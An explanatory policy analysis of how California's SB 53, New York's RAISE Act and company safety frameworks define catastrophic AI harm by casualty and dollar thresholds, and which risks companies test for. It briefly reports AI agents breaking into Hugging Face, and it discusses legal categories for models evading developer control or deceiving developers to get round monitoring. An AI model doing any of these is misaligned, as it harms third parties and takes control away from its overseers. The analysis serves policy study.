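# Casualty and dollar thresholds for catastrophic AI risk, and which harms AI companies test for

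## From a definition of harm to a safety test

Laws and company policies on advanced AI increasingly define a catastrophe by the number of casualties or the dollar value of damage. The clearest example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), which covers frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to train. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). OpenAI's thresholds are much higher. Its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

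A harm threshold is a fixed amount of death, injury or financial loss above which a harm counts as catastrophic or severe. Engineers cannot test a model against it directly, because running a model does not show how many people it will kill. Instead, the company picks the kinds of risk that could plausibly reach the threshold, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each one, it writes a threat model, which describes a path from a model's ability, through an actor and a series of events, to the harm. It uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it thinks that path becomes feasible. A dangerous-capability evaluation then checks whether a given model has reached that level, and if it has, the company adds safeguards. If the company leaves out a harm early in this process, it never writes a threat model for that harm and so never runs this kind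 of test for it.

### A pathogen, step by step

OpenAI has published enough about biological weapons to trace each step from its definition of harm to its safety tests. Its *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework, the company's own policy for finding and managing severe risks. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI also has a compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets the new frontier AI laws. When OpenAI (2026) released this second policy in May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

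The *Preparedness Framework* starts from a threshold of thousands of casualties. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which risks to track. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, the company must be able to measure the capability involved, and the harm must be severe enough. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet these criteria.

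The next step is the threat model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes two levels of biological danger, a novice who wants to make a known pathogen and an expert who wants to make a new one. OpenAI hypothesizes that a main obstacle for the novice is laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge gained at the bench and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. The company therefore worries more about a user who keeps coming back for help with each new problem than about a single bad answer. It worked out three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It has shown the details to selected outsiders but has not made them public, since they might help an attacker.

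A model reaches the "High" capability threshold if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without a human when connected to laboratory equipment.

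OpenAI relied mainly on four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge to judge whether Astra had reached High. One consists of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1% on it. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, about the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, though on one of them only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, but said that studies of how much the model helps people in a real laboratory might still change that conclusion.

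The hypothesis about where novices get stuck is the only link between a definition of harm based on thousands of deaths and a percentage score on a virology quiz. If acquiring or spreading the agent turned out to be the harder part, a high score would be weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse in place before release, and stronger security for the model itself. For Astra, the safeguards include training the model to refuse, automated monitoring and banning accounts. In the autumn, SecureBio tested the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that an early variant, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test on evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a variant that refused every request. The variants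 with full production safeguards had refused all along. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the biological evaluations, threat modelling and safeguards in the same order as before. The rating is still High, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

The compliance framework starts instead from California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Even on the lowest reading of the *Preparedness Framework*'s "thousands" and "hundreds of billions", the two harm thresholds differ by a factor of 40 in lives and 200 in dollars. Yet the compliance framework's second biological tier repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s High threshold almost word for word, and its third tier repeats Critical. So in this category, a much lower harm threshold came with the same capability threshold. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI built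 the newer document from parts of the older approach and may have reused an existing capability threshold when a fresh start from 50 deaths would have produced a different one.

Other companies follow much the same steps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve published policies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common threat models. The biological thresholds differ in how much expertise they assume the person using the model has. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, assumes only introductory biology, while Microsoft's High level includes a moderately skilled person with a science or engineering education. Google DeepMind's threshold instead depends on whether the model's help adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic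 has revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons since METR's comparison, according to the list of policy changes in its *Risk Report* (2026).

### Three kinds of threshold

Public discussion often runs together three quite different things under the word "threshold".

| Kind | What it measures | Example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Deaths, injuries or money lost | More than 50 people, or $1 billion, in a single incident (SB 53) | Which outcomes count as catastrophic |
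| Capability threshold | What a model can do | Helping a novice make a known pathogen (OpenAI) | When a company adds safeguards |
| Scope threshold | The size of a model or a company | More than 10^26 training operations; more than $500 million in yearly revenue (SB 53) | Which models and developers the law covers |

When a company announces that a model has "crossed a threshold", it nearly always means a capability threshold, which a model can cross without anyone being harmed. SB 53 sets numbers only for harm and scope thresholds. It leaves capability thresholds to large developers, who must describe in a published framework how they define and assess them.

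A model can easily meet one of these thresholds without meeting the other. The law covers a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, even if it has no knowledge of biology. A model trained with less computing that could guide a novice in making a pathogen would pass the capability threshold but fall outside the law. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warn that models below the computing threshold still carry risk, and that better algorithms could make more dangerous abilities possible with less computing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* avoids this problem because it does not depend on the legal computing thresholds.

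California's legislators expected the scope thresholds to become outdated. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

### Four invented cases

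A harm threshold is easiest to apply when the harm happens all at once and has an obvious cause, but many harms are spread out over time or have no obvious cause. The four cases below are invented, and their numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates.

- Release: someone makes a pathogen with a model's help, and it kills 500 people in one outbreak.
- Shared fault: one flaw in a widely used model costs 10,000 firms $200,000 each, or $2 billion in all.
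- Small risk: using a chatbot adds a one-in-ten-million yearly risk of death for each of a billion users, which comes to about 100 deaths a year.
- Slow harm: people's reliance on AI advice causes 20 deaths a year for ten years, 200 in all.

Most people picture an event like Release when they hear the word "catastrophe". The other three show different ways that harm can reach a large total without looking like a catastrophe.

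Small risk is a diffuse harm, meaning one spread over many people who each suffer or risk little. Using the chatbot for fifty years would raise someone's risk of dying by five in a million, which few people would give up anything to avoid. After five years, the total deaths among users equal those in Release.

In Shared fault, no single loss is large, but the losses are correlated, meaning that they occur together because they share a cause. Suppose the flaw has a 1% chance of causing these losses in any given year. The average loss is then $20 million a year, but the actual loss is nothing in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and $2 billion in the other. Now suppose instead that each of the 10,000 firms has its own separate 1% risk of losing $200,000 each year. The average is still $20 million, but about 100 firms lose money in a typical year and the total is usually close to the average.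 Comparing only the averages would miss that, in practice, only the shared flaw can produce a $2 billion loss.

Slow harm builds over months or years with no single moment of loss. At 20 deaths a year, the total takes two and a half years to reach 50. These properties can overlap. Slow harm may also be diffuse, if the advice does very little damage to each of many people, and a fault that many firms share may cause financial losses for years before anyone notices it.

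### What distortion would mean

Critics worry that harm thresholds distort testing. Judging whether they do requires a way to measure the size of a harm before it happens. The usual measure is expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its size and adding the results. If Release had a 1% chance of happening each year, its expected harm would be five deaths a year. It would need a 20% yearly chance to match the 100 deaths of Small risk, and a 4% chance to match the 20 a year of Slow harm.

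Distortion means that a company tests less for a harm than the harm's expected size warrants, and would test more if the threshold were drawn differently. Showing distortion requires separate evidence that testing falls short and that the threshold is the cause.

The shortfall is harder to establish than it may seem, because companies also test for harms outside the chain. The Astra system card reports evaluations of how the model handles conversations about self-harm and how well it avoids encouraging emotional reliance in teenagers, neither of which is part of the *Preparedness Framework*. Counting only the tests that a safety framework calls for would therefore overstate the neglect. OpenAI also defends its high bar as proportionate, on the grounds that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms and the bar exists to give the most severe risks attention "commensurate with their magnitude".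 Critics who complain of distortion are also appealing to proportion, so the two sides disagree about whether a severity cut-off achieves it.

A company may leave a harm untested for reasons unrelated to where the threshold lies. It may have no good way to measure the harm, or it may think that a test before release is the wrong tool. For example, OpenAI names harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to interfere in an election, as one of the four risk categories in the compliance framework, so the definition does not exclude it. But the company has no settled capability tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release will often work better than evaluation beforehand. If that is the real reason, changing the harm threshold would not lead to more tests.

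## What the laws and company policies count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 counts a harm as catastrophic only if it is large enough, comes from a single incident, and follows from one of a few kinds of model behaviour. A harm that fails either of the last two conditions is excluded, however large its total. New York has since copied the wording into its own law, so any gap in the definition now exists in both states.

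The definition sets the minimum a company must assess and write about. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state regular summaries about the models it uses internally. The Act forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report a serious danger. It does not forbid companies from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and companies may also test for other harms.

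### California's definition, part by part

The Act counts deaths and serious injuries equally toward its casualty threshold, which is "more than 50 people" in AGORA's copy of the text. Fifty-one serious injuries would therefore meet it, but 50 deaths would not. The Act does not define a serious injury. Meeting either the casualty or the dollar threshold is enough, but the two cannot be combined, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage would not qualify.

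Only damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, counts toward the billion-dollar threshold. Stolen funds presumably qualify. Lost wages and lost sales are less certain, since a firm can lose sales without losing anything it owned. A fall in the value of shares never counts. If it did, the stock market's reaction to a minor AI incident could be enough to make it a catastrophe. The dollar threshold does not rise with inflation, so it would fall in real terms as prices rose, while the casualty threshold stayed the same. If prices grew by 3% a year, a billion dollars would buy about a quarter less after ten years.

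The Act also requires that the harm arise "from a single incident", and it does not define an incident either. There is some doubt about whether this rule applies to deaths, because the phrase comes directly after the words about property. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) removed most of that doubt in its September analysis of the bill, where it applied the rule to both casualties and property. Reading the phrase as covering only property would also produce an odd law. The list of model behaviours depends on the same phrase, so any 51 deaths to which a frontier model contributed would count, whatever the model had done.

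That list, the conduct list, has three entries:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of the model's developer or user

The weapons and cyberattack entries treat human involvement in opposite ways. The weapons entry covers a terrorist who follows a model's advice, but the cyberattack entry, on a plain reading, does not cover a gang that directs a model through an attack on a bank, even if the bank loses more than a billion dollars. Because the gang is supervising the model, the attack would count only if the model also escaped someone's control.

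Under the causal test, the developer's work on the model, or its use or release of it, must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the risk of this happening must be "foreseeable and material". The Act sets fixed numbers for the size of the harm but attaches no probability to these words. If Release, the invented outbreak that kills 500 people, had a 1% chance of happening each year, a company would have to decide whether that was a material risk. Three business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, complained to the Assembly committee about a related vagueness in the whistleblower rules. They said employees and companies could disagree about what meets the threshold, and asked for a bright line.

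Finally, the Act excludes risks from three sources. The first is lawful activity by the federal government. The second is a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This mostly repeats the causal test. The third, which matters most in practice, is information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. This exclusion does not cover information that is available only from another company's foundation model.

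This exclusion fits the advice of an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, which urged lawmakers to focus on the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. The exclusion is harder to apply when the facts are public but scattered. The Assembly committee argued that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. On that view, a model's step-by-step guidance is not "substantially similar" to the papers it draws on. The word "form" in the statute supports this view, but a developer could argue the opposite about a model that does little more than summarise a textbook.

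California's SB 53 requires both a listed type of conduct and a minimum scale of harm for a risk to count as catastrophic, but summaries sometimes miss this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty and dollar figures as one kind of catastrophic risk and each type of conduct as another. Under that reading, any model that evaded its developer's control would pose a catastrophic risk, even if it couldn't hurt anyone.

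### How the wording changed

California's first attempt was much broader. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It gave no number for mass casualties. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, only mass casualties counted. An attack that contaminated a city without hurting many people could still have qualified under the last category, which covered other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity". The bill also adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year.

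SB 1047 did not require the damage to come from a single incident. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, summarised the money threshold as damage from "related incidents", but the definition sent to the governor does not use that phrase. The closest wording is in the entry on critical infrastructure, which covers "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". The entry on crimes refers to damage from a model "engaging in conduct" and does not mention incidents.

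Newsom vetoed the bill. In the parts of his veto message that the Assembly committee quoted, he objected that the bill's scope thresholds covered only the largest and most expensive models and that the bill ignored where those models were used, but he did not object to its harm threshold.

SB 53 followed in 2025. In July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) first analysed it, the draft required more than 100 casualties or $1 billion of damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, the casualty threshold had fallen to 50 and the words "scheme, or course of conduct" had been removed. The bill also covered a narrower range of conduct. The July draft included models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, which would have covered a gang using a model to help it attack a bank. It also included any serious or violent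 felony that a model committed with limited human intervention. The final text names four crimes and applies only if the model commits them without meaningful oversight.

Halving the casualty threshold widened the definition to include sudden disasters with between 51 and 100 casualties, but dropping "scheme, or course of conduct" narrowed it by removing harms that build up through repetition. Suppose a model, with nobody supervising it, steals $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year, for a total of $2 billion. Theft is on the conduct list, and the July draft would have treated the thefts as one scheme. Under the final text, a developer could argue that they are 200 separate incidents, each a hundredth of the required size.

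The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, set its threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. It didn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and it covered any unsupervised conduct by a model that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Harm done by a human attacker counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attack was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that SB 53 has none of these conditions. The RAISE Act also went further than SB 53 by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

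According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole bill with an almost word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, and legislators won back a handful of stronger provisions. The amended act, as the New York State Senate published it, uses California's definition of catastrophe, with its 50-person threshold, single-incident rule, conduct list and exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same definition. The amended act also dropped the ban on risky releases.

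| Text | People | Money | Must the harm come from one incident? | Model behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | No | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight; comparable grave harms |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Weapons; conducting or assisting cyberattacks; serious crimes with limited human intervention; evading control |
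| SB 53, final | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | Weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control |
| RAISE Act, as passed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No | Weapons; crimes with no meaningful human intervention |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | Same as SB 53, final |
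| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | No list in the definition |

### Where the numbers came from

The legislative record explains why California wanted a high threshold, but not why it chose these figures. In July, the Assembly committee wrote that the threshold was high so that the bill would capture "only the most dire situations". That reason would equally support a threshold of 30 or 1,000 people instead of 100. In September, the committee gave no reason for 50 or for $1 billion. It listed thirteen ways in which lawmakers had narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, but did not mention the new casualty figure, which made the bill broader. The legislature's findings at the start of the Act do not discuss the figures either. The drafters may have given reasons elsewhere, in negotiations or floor debates.

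The casualty and dollar thresholds do not appear to have been calculated from each other. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50 while the dollar threshold stayed the same, which doubled the implied value of a casualty from about $10 million to about $20 million. New York's use of the same numbers adds little support for them, because it adopted them along with the rest of California's text.

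New York's thresholds are easier to revisit than California's. From 2028, New York's enforcement office must publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the act. The office could therefore propose a different casualty figure or a looser single-incident rule, though the legislature would have to agree. California's yearly review does not cover the thresholds.

### What companies count

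OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets higher thresholds than any of these laws but has fewer conditions. It counts economic damage in general, while California counts only property. It doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident or from a listed type of conduct. The *Preparedness Framework* partly makes up for this in its criteria for tracking a risk, which require, among other things, that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

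Google DeepMind gives no number of deaths for the "severe scale" in its biological threshold. Anthropic also left the numbers out of its letter to the California legislature supporting SB 53. The letter, which the Assembly committee reproduced, described catastrophic risks as ones that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". A definition without numbers lets a company consider harms that would fall just short of a fixed line, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has wrongly excluded a harm.

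The European Union's AI Act classifies models as dangerous without counting casualties. By default, it treats a model as posing "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Regulators can also consider other measures, including how many people and businesses use the model. California's expert group cited this approach as an example of flexible scope thresholds, in a passage that the Assembly committee quoted. The number of users matters for a harm like Small risk, which is large only because a billion people use the chatbot. SB 53 has no threshold based on the number of users.

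### The four cases under SB 53

Only Release clearly meets California's definition.

| Case | More than 50 people or $1 billion? | Single incident? | On the conduct list? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Yes: 500 deaths | Yes | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | Yes |
| Shared fault | Yes: $2 billion, if the losses are property losses | Unclear | No | No |
| Small risk | Yes: about 100 deaths a year | No | No | No |
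| Slow harm | Yes: the total passes 50 in the third year | No | No | No |

Even Release depends on details that the case leaves open. If the model only repeated instructions that anyone could find online in much the same form, the exclusion for public information would apply, and the 500 deaths would not count. The company must also have been able to foresee the risk. But an outbreak that starts with one release is clearly a single incident.

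A shared fault would not count as a catastrophe, because an ordinary defect is not a weapon, a crime or an escape from control, which are the kinds of conduct on the list. The single-incident rule might also exclude it, depending on whether a court treated the flaw as one incident or each of the 10,000 failures as a separate one. If the defect let human hackers into the firms' systems, it still would not count, because the hackers would be carrying out the cyberattack, not the model.

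In both analyses, the committee warned that widespread use of a few models could leave health care and finance open to "systemic failures" if a model had flaws or bugs. It took its classification of risks from the *International AI Safety Report*, which separates malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but the Act's findings mention only the first two. A flaw shared by everyone who uses a model is partly a malfunction, but the examples in the findings are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Leaving out shared flaws therefore looks more like a choice about what the law should cover than a drafting error.

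In the Small risk case, the death toll easily exceeds 50, but each death is a separate incident with one victim. The chatbot also does nothing on the conduct list. Slow harm fails to qualify for the same two reasons. Bad advice that leads to a death may be negligent or even reckless, but that does not make it murder or assault, and the Act leaves out manslaughter.

The casualty and dollar thresholds therefore exclude none of the four cases if losses are added up over enough time, so lowering the casualty threshold from 50 people to 10 would not change which cases count. Removing only the single-incident rule would not change this either, because the conduct list would still exclude the three cases that fail. If legislators removed only the conduct list, Shared fault might count, depending on what qualifies as an incident. Small risk and Slow harm would count only if legislators removed both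 restrictions.

Two of the abandoned texts came closer to covering them. The RAISE Act as passed did not require the deaths to come from a single incident, so Slow harm would have reached the threshold of 100 deaths after five years. It might then have counted if the advice was so reckless that a human who gave it would have committed a crime. Shared fault might have counted under SB 1047's category for comparable grave harms, though a developer could have argued that a $200,000 loss at each of 10,000 firms does not threaten public safety or security.

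The pattern is reversed for OpenAI. Its numbers exclude all four cases, including Release, whose 500 deaths fall short of "thousands". Small risk would reach 2,000 deaths after twenty years, and OpenAI's definition has no time limit, but the harm would hardly be immediate. OpenAI still tests for biological weapons, because other pathogens could kill far more people.

### Critical safety incidents

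SB 53 also uses a second term, "critical safety incident", which is easy to confuse with catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is something that might happen, and companies must plan for it. A critical safety incident is something that has happened, and companies must report it. The Act recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
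- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The threshold for reporting an incident is often far below 50 people. One injury is enough if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and a model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if no one is hurt. But the deception must indicate a higher catastrophic risk, so the 50-person threshold, the single-incident rule and the list of conduct still apply indirectly. A model that hid a trivial shortcut from its developer would probably not meet the definition.

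The July draft would have required many more reports. It counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if no one was harmed, and any real deception of the developer that targeted its controls. The Assembly committee said the later change limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. As a result, if a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model, the theft would not count under the unauthorised access category until someone died or was injured. A separate version of the definition, which helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect, also includes property damage from stolen weights.

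A developer in California has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York covers the same four kinds of incident and has the same 24-hour rule, but otherwise allows only 72 hours. That period can start before the company is certain that an incident has occurred, once it knows enough to reasonably believe so.

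Members of the public can also report incidents, and from 2027 California will publish a yearly anonymised summary. But a death from bad advice is a critical safety incident only if it involves stolen weights, a loss of control or a catastrophic risk. In Slow harm, a company could learn of all 200 deaths over ten years without having to report any of them. It would not have to report the losses in Shared fault either. The state's summary could therefore show no incidents in a year when either harm occurred, and legislators would need other evidence to judge whether their definition is too narrow.

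## How the definitions decide which risks get tracked

A harm can fit a definition of catastrophe and still go untested, because a company must also choose which kinds of risk to track across models. OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework* requires a risk to meet five criteria before it becomes a "Tracked Category". OpenAI measures the risks in these categories at every major release and prepares safeguards against them in advance. It introduced the criteria in April 2025 and credits them in part to Meta's equivalent policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*.

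In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) instead looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would precede any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It settled on cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called the list almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep searching for unknown categories. The company was working back from imagined disasters to their warning signs, whereas with the criteria it starts from a proposed risk and checks for reasons to leave it out.

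### What each criterion removes

The first criterion is that the risk be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model's ability to severe harm. This excludes dangers that nobody has yet worked out in detail. OpenAI cited immature threat models as its reason for not tracking a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Slow harm, the invented case in which reliance on AI advice causes 20 deaths a year, might also fail this criterion. Researchers could find a higher death rate among people who relied on the advice without being able to trace how the advice led to the deaths.

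A risk must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This requirement can exclude very severe risks. Nuclear weapons were on the 2023 list, and one could kill thousands of people, but OpenAI stopped tracking them in 2025. Its main explanation was that the necessary expertise is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which have more to do with whether the risk is plausible than whether it is measurable.

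OpenAI could meet this criterion by creating a new test, but in practice risks that already have tests have an advantage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, describes the tracked categories as "established areas where we have mature evaluations". A neglected risk has few tests, so it stays off the list that would give OpenAI a reason to develop more. OpenAI partly offsets this with a second list, the Research Categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and evaluations. This list includes nuclear and radiological weapons and four other categories, which mostly concern models acting on their own or undermining safety measures.

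The third criterion, severity, uses the harm threshold. OpenAI applies it to a whole area of capability, and one plausible threat model that reaches thousands of casualties is enough for the area to qualify. Once an area qualifies, the harm threshold has little effect. The High threshold for biology, for example, covers help with any known biological threat, including one that would kill 500 people, as in Release. But if an area's worst plausible case falls just short of the harm threshold, OpenAI tracks nothing in that area.

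OpenAI also doesn't seem to calculate whether a risk meets its threshold. It tracks AI self-improvement because faster AI research could create new dangers more quickly than the company can find and control them. That may well be a severe risk, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many deaths or how much financial damage it could cause.

An outcome is "net new" only if nobody could have brought it about with the tools of 2021, which excludes harms that AI merely continues. But OpenAI also counts an old harm as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, for a different kind of attacker or at a lower cost. The cost criterion could admit many old harms, such as fraud, if AI makes them almost free to commit. The fixed date also prevents a risk from dropping out simply because last year's model already posed it, which could happen if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it.

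The fifth criterion requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel its severe effects at once or that there is no feasible way to prevent them after the outcome has occurred. If Slow harm caused a thousand times as many deaths, it would kill 20,000 people a year, or 200,000 in ten years, which easily exceeds "thousands". But it would probably fail the fifth criterion however many people it killed, because the deaths would be spread over a decade and OpenAI could reduce them at any point by retraining the model or warning its users.

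A good argument for this rule is that testing before release is most valuable when a mistake can't be corrected later, while a company that can correct a mistake may do better to watch for it after release. But this only works if somebody notices the harm. If the 200,000 deaths looked like ordinary suicides, accidents and untreated illnesses, a feasible remedy might go unused for years, and it would come too late for the people who died in the meantime. OpenAI's wording leaves some room for a broader reading, under which a dependence on AI that became too entrenched to undo would count as irremediable.

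### What tracking costs

OpenAI defends its high harm threshold as a way to give the gravest risks proportionate attention. Tracking a risk can also be very burdensome. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a higher standard.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed some of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release and put its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which increased the computing power needed for the monitored activity by about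 20%. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

No company could respond this way to every harm its models might cause, so it has to choose among them. The need to choose doesn't determine which criteria it should use. For a slow harm, the right response might be a yearly study of users, which would cost far less than halting training.

OpenAI still used the April 2025 version when it rated Astra in September. The revision it announced in August is meant to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release. In August, the company didn't mention changing the harm threshold or the five criteria.

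### Manipulation, in and out

The use of AI to change what people believe and do has moved between lists more than most risks, so it helps separate the effect of casualty and dollar thresholds from other causes.

In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk and defined four levels of it. A model at the lowest level could write something as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one at Medium could match a typical newspaper opinion piece. A model at High could be as persuasive as someone able to change a whole country. At Critical, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised not to release a model still rated above Medium with safeguards in place.

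In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not make it a Research Category. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It said it would rely on its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would therefore stop assessing models for persuasion risks before release.

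OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. It probably passes "net new", since the 2023 version defined the danger largely as a model making persuasive content almost free to produce. It more likely failed on measurement. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the change partly because manipulation is hard to evaluate before release. The fifth criterion is another likely obstacle, because opinions usually shift gradually and people can argue back.

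OpenAI's severity criterion measures harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A campaign that swung a national election might cause none of these in an amount that an analyst could establish. Lowering the threshold from thousands of people to ten would not fix this, because the criterion doesn't count the main harm.

Critics disputed that the risk had become less important. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agreed that society must provide part of the answer but thought this did not excuse OpenAI, given how its own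 Critical level had described the danger. These objections don't show that a usable test existed, but they are relevant to the decision to leave persuasion off the research list too, because a lack of good tests is a reason to put a risk on that list.

Five months later, by contrast, Google announced a "critical capability level" for manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Google uses the term for a capability threshold tied to severe harm. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way that would reasonably result in severe harm. Google still calls the level exploratory.

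The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also treats manipulation as slower than other threats. It cites the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to require costlier protection against model theft. Google therefore uses the speed of a harm to set the strength of one safeguard, whereas OpenAI uses it to decide whether to track the risk at all.

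In May 2026, OpenAI included manipulation again, this time in its compliance framework, which defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. Anthropic's compliance framework, introduced in December 2025 just before SB 53 took effect, originally listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic had added harmful manipulation by July 2026, but its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has no threshold for it.

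| Document | Harm threshold | Written to comply with the law? | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI) | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Left out |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident | Yes | Listed, without settled tiers |
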